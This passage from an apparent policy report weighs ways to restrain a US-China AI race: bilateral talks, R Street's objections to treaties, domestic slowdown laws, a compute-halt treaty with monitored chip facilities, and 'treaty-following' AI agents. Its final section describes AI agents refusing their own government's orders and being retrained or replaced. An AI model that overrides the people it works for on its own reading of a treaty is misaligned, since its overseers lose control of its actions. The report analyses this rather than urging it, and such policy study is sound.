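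Sheehan argues that the talks would also correct each side's tendency to assume the worst, because officials can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about a risk. In an assurance game, a government that heard convincing answers about testing could trust its rival enough to hold back, as with the news of the halted data centre in the earlier example. But a rival can test its models carefully and still build them as fast as possible.

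A government that came to think it could win the race safely would speed up, and it would break no promise by doing so. The better its safety research had gone, the sooner this might happen. The talks might lead it to share its safety method, which would make the race less dangerous but not slower. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

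The R Street Institute objects on principle to going beyond dialogue, because it thinks formal limits favour whoever breaks them. It cites Japan, which left the naval treaty system and built the warships it wanted after other navies had spent years planning around the limits. It also cites the Soviet Union, which secretly built one of the largest germ-weapon programmes in history while remaining in the Biological Weapons Convention.

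The naval example is weaker than it looks. Japan gave notice in December 1934 but remained bound by the Washington treaty until the end of 1936. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, ten months before Japan started the *Yamato*. The institute has a point about planning, because Britain was still observing the gun limit in a newer treaty, and its ships were little more than half the *Yamato*'s size. President Nixon had given up the American germ weapons programme in 1969, three years before the convention, so the treaty did not cause American restraint. The Soviet case mainly shows the danger of a ban without inspections.

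R Street thinks inspections would be of little use for AI, because a research programme that complied with a treaty would look just like one that did not. This seems too strong for large training runs, though it may well be true of small experiments. Under its advice, no agreement would stop Washington if it decided it could win the AI race safely, which the institute would count as an advantage. But if Beijing decided so first, the United States would have no limit to invoke and no inspectors to warn it.

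### Slowing companies by law

Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in the September essay, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed development and said this had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals at home and abroad, and a law covering every US company would remove the domestic part of that problem.

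Under the November essay's proposal for such a law, frontier developers would have to assess risks, admit outside evaluators and let others test their models, and the government could block a dangerous training run. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. If China did not wait and each wait shortened the American lead by its full length, the seven-month lead that Finke assumes would cover three waits of 60 days or two of 90.

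The law would bind American companies but not the American government, which could repeal it or approve the run. A president who believed the United States could win safely would face at most domestic resistance of the kind that slowed Reagan's missile defence tests. If China's government believed that China could win safely, the law would not affect it, and American companies would have a strong argument for repeal.

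Chinese experts have so far shown little interest in matching the slowdown. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, at a forum in Hong Kong. Gong said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. But Gao would restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals or exceed their design limits, a concern close to Amodei's about AI that builds its own successors. Two national laws aimed at the same danger could count as state practice, but they would fall far short of customary law unless each government also said the other had a right to expect them. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said at the same forum that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits, and any such law would have to deal with that difficulty.

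### Stopping together

Plan A relies on each side's threat to resume training, and in Gan's model it weakens as both sides add chips. A change of belief could end the plan much sooner. If one government came to value undetected cheating above about 3.9, instead of the 3.2 Gan assumes, no level of monitoring that both sides would accept could deter it, even on the first day. That calculation holds everything else fixed, but a government that had stopped fearing accidents would probably also mind an open race less, which would weaken the threat to resume one.

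Scher and co-authors propose much stricter restraint. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer. Members could respond to a dangerous project with economic pressure or sabotage, and in extreme cases with force. Scher and co-authors acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

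The halt is meant to last until development can continue safely, so a government with a promising method could ask the others to lift it. If they refused and that government left the treaty, the others might treat its data centres as a threat to their survival. A small state would have to take the implied threat of force seriously, but such a threat is much less believable against a nuclear power, because carrying it out could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to prevent.

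The draft has a more reliable way to delay a great power. Because the chips would already be in monitored buildings, a government could not easily start a large run without others noticing. It would also have to make up for lost research time, much as the states that left the landmine convention had to replace the mines they had destroyed. However, the facility rule would not cover groups of up to 16 chips, which are large enough for many of the algorithmic advances that Scher describes. The research ban would cover such work but would be the hardest part of the treaty to check.

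### Agents that refuse

Treaty-following AI would act before a breach, not after it. If a government ordered its AI agents to prepare a training run the treaty forbade, the agents would refuse, whether or not the government's rival found out. The more of its AI research the agents did, the harder it would be for the government to go ahead without them.

A government that believed it could win safely would have to retrain the agents, replace them or fall back on human staff, all of which would take time. If retraining took two months and left traces a rival could find, the pause in Gan's model could hold until about month 28 instead of month 19.

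Patell and Guest raise doubts about the agents' reliability. The agents would also have to interpret the treaty in cases its drafters had not foreseen, and each government would be tempted to train its agents on its own reading. A government could also run a second set of agents that refused nothing. To rule that out, inspectors would need to know which models were running on every large group of chips, including undeclared groups.
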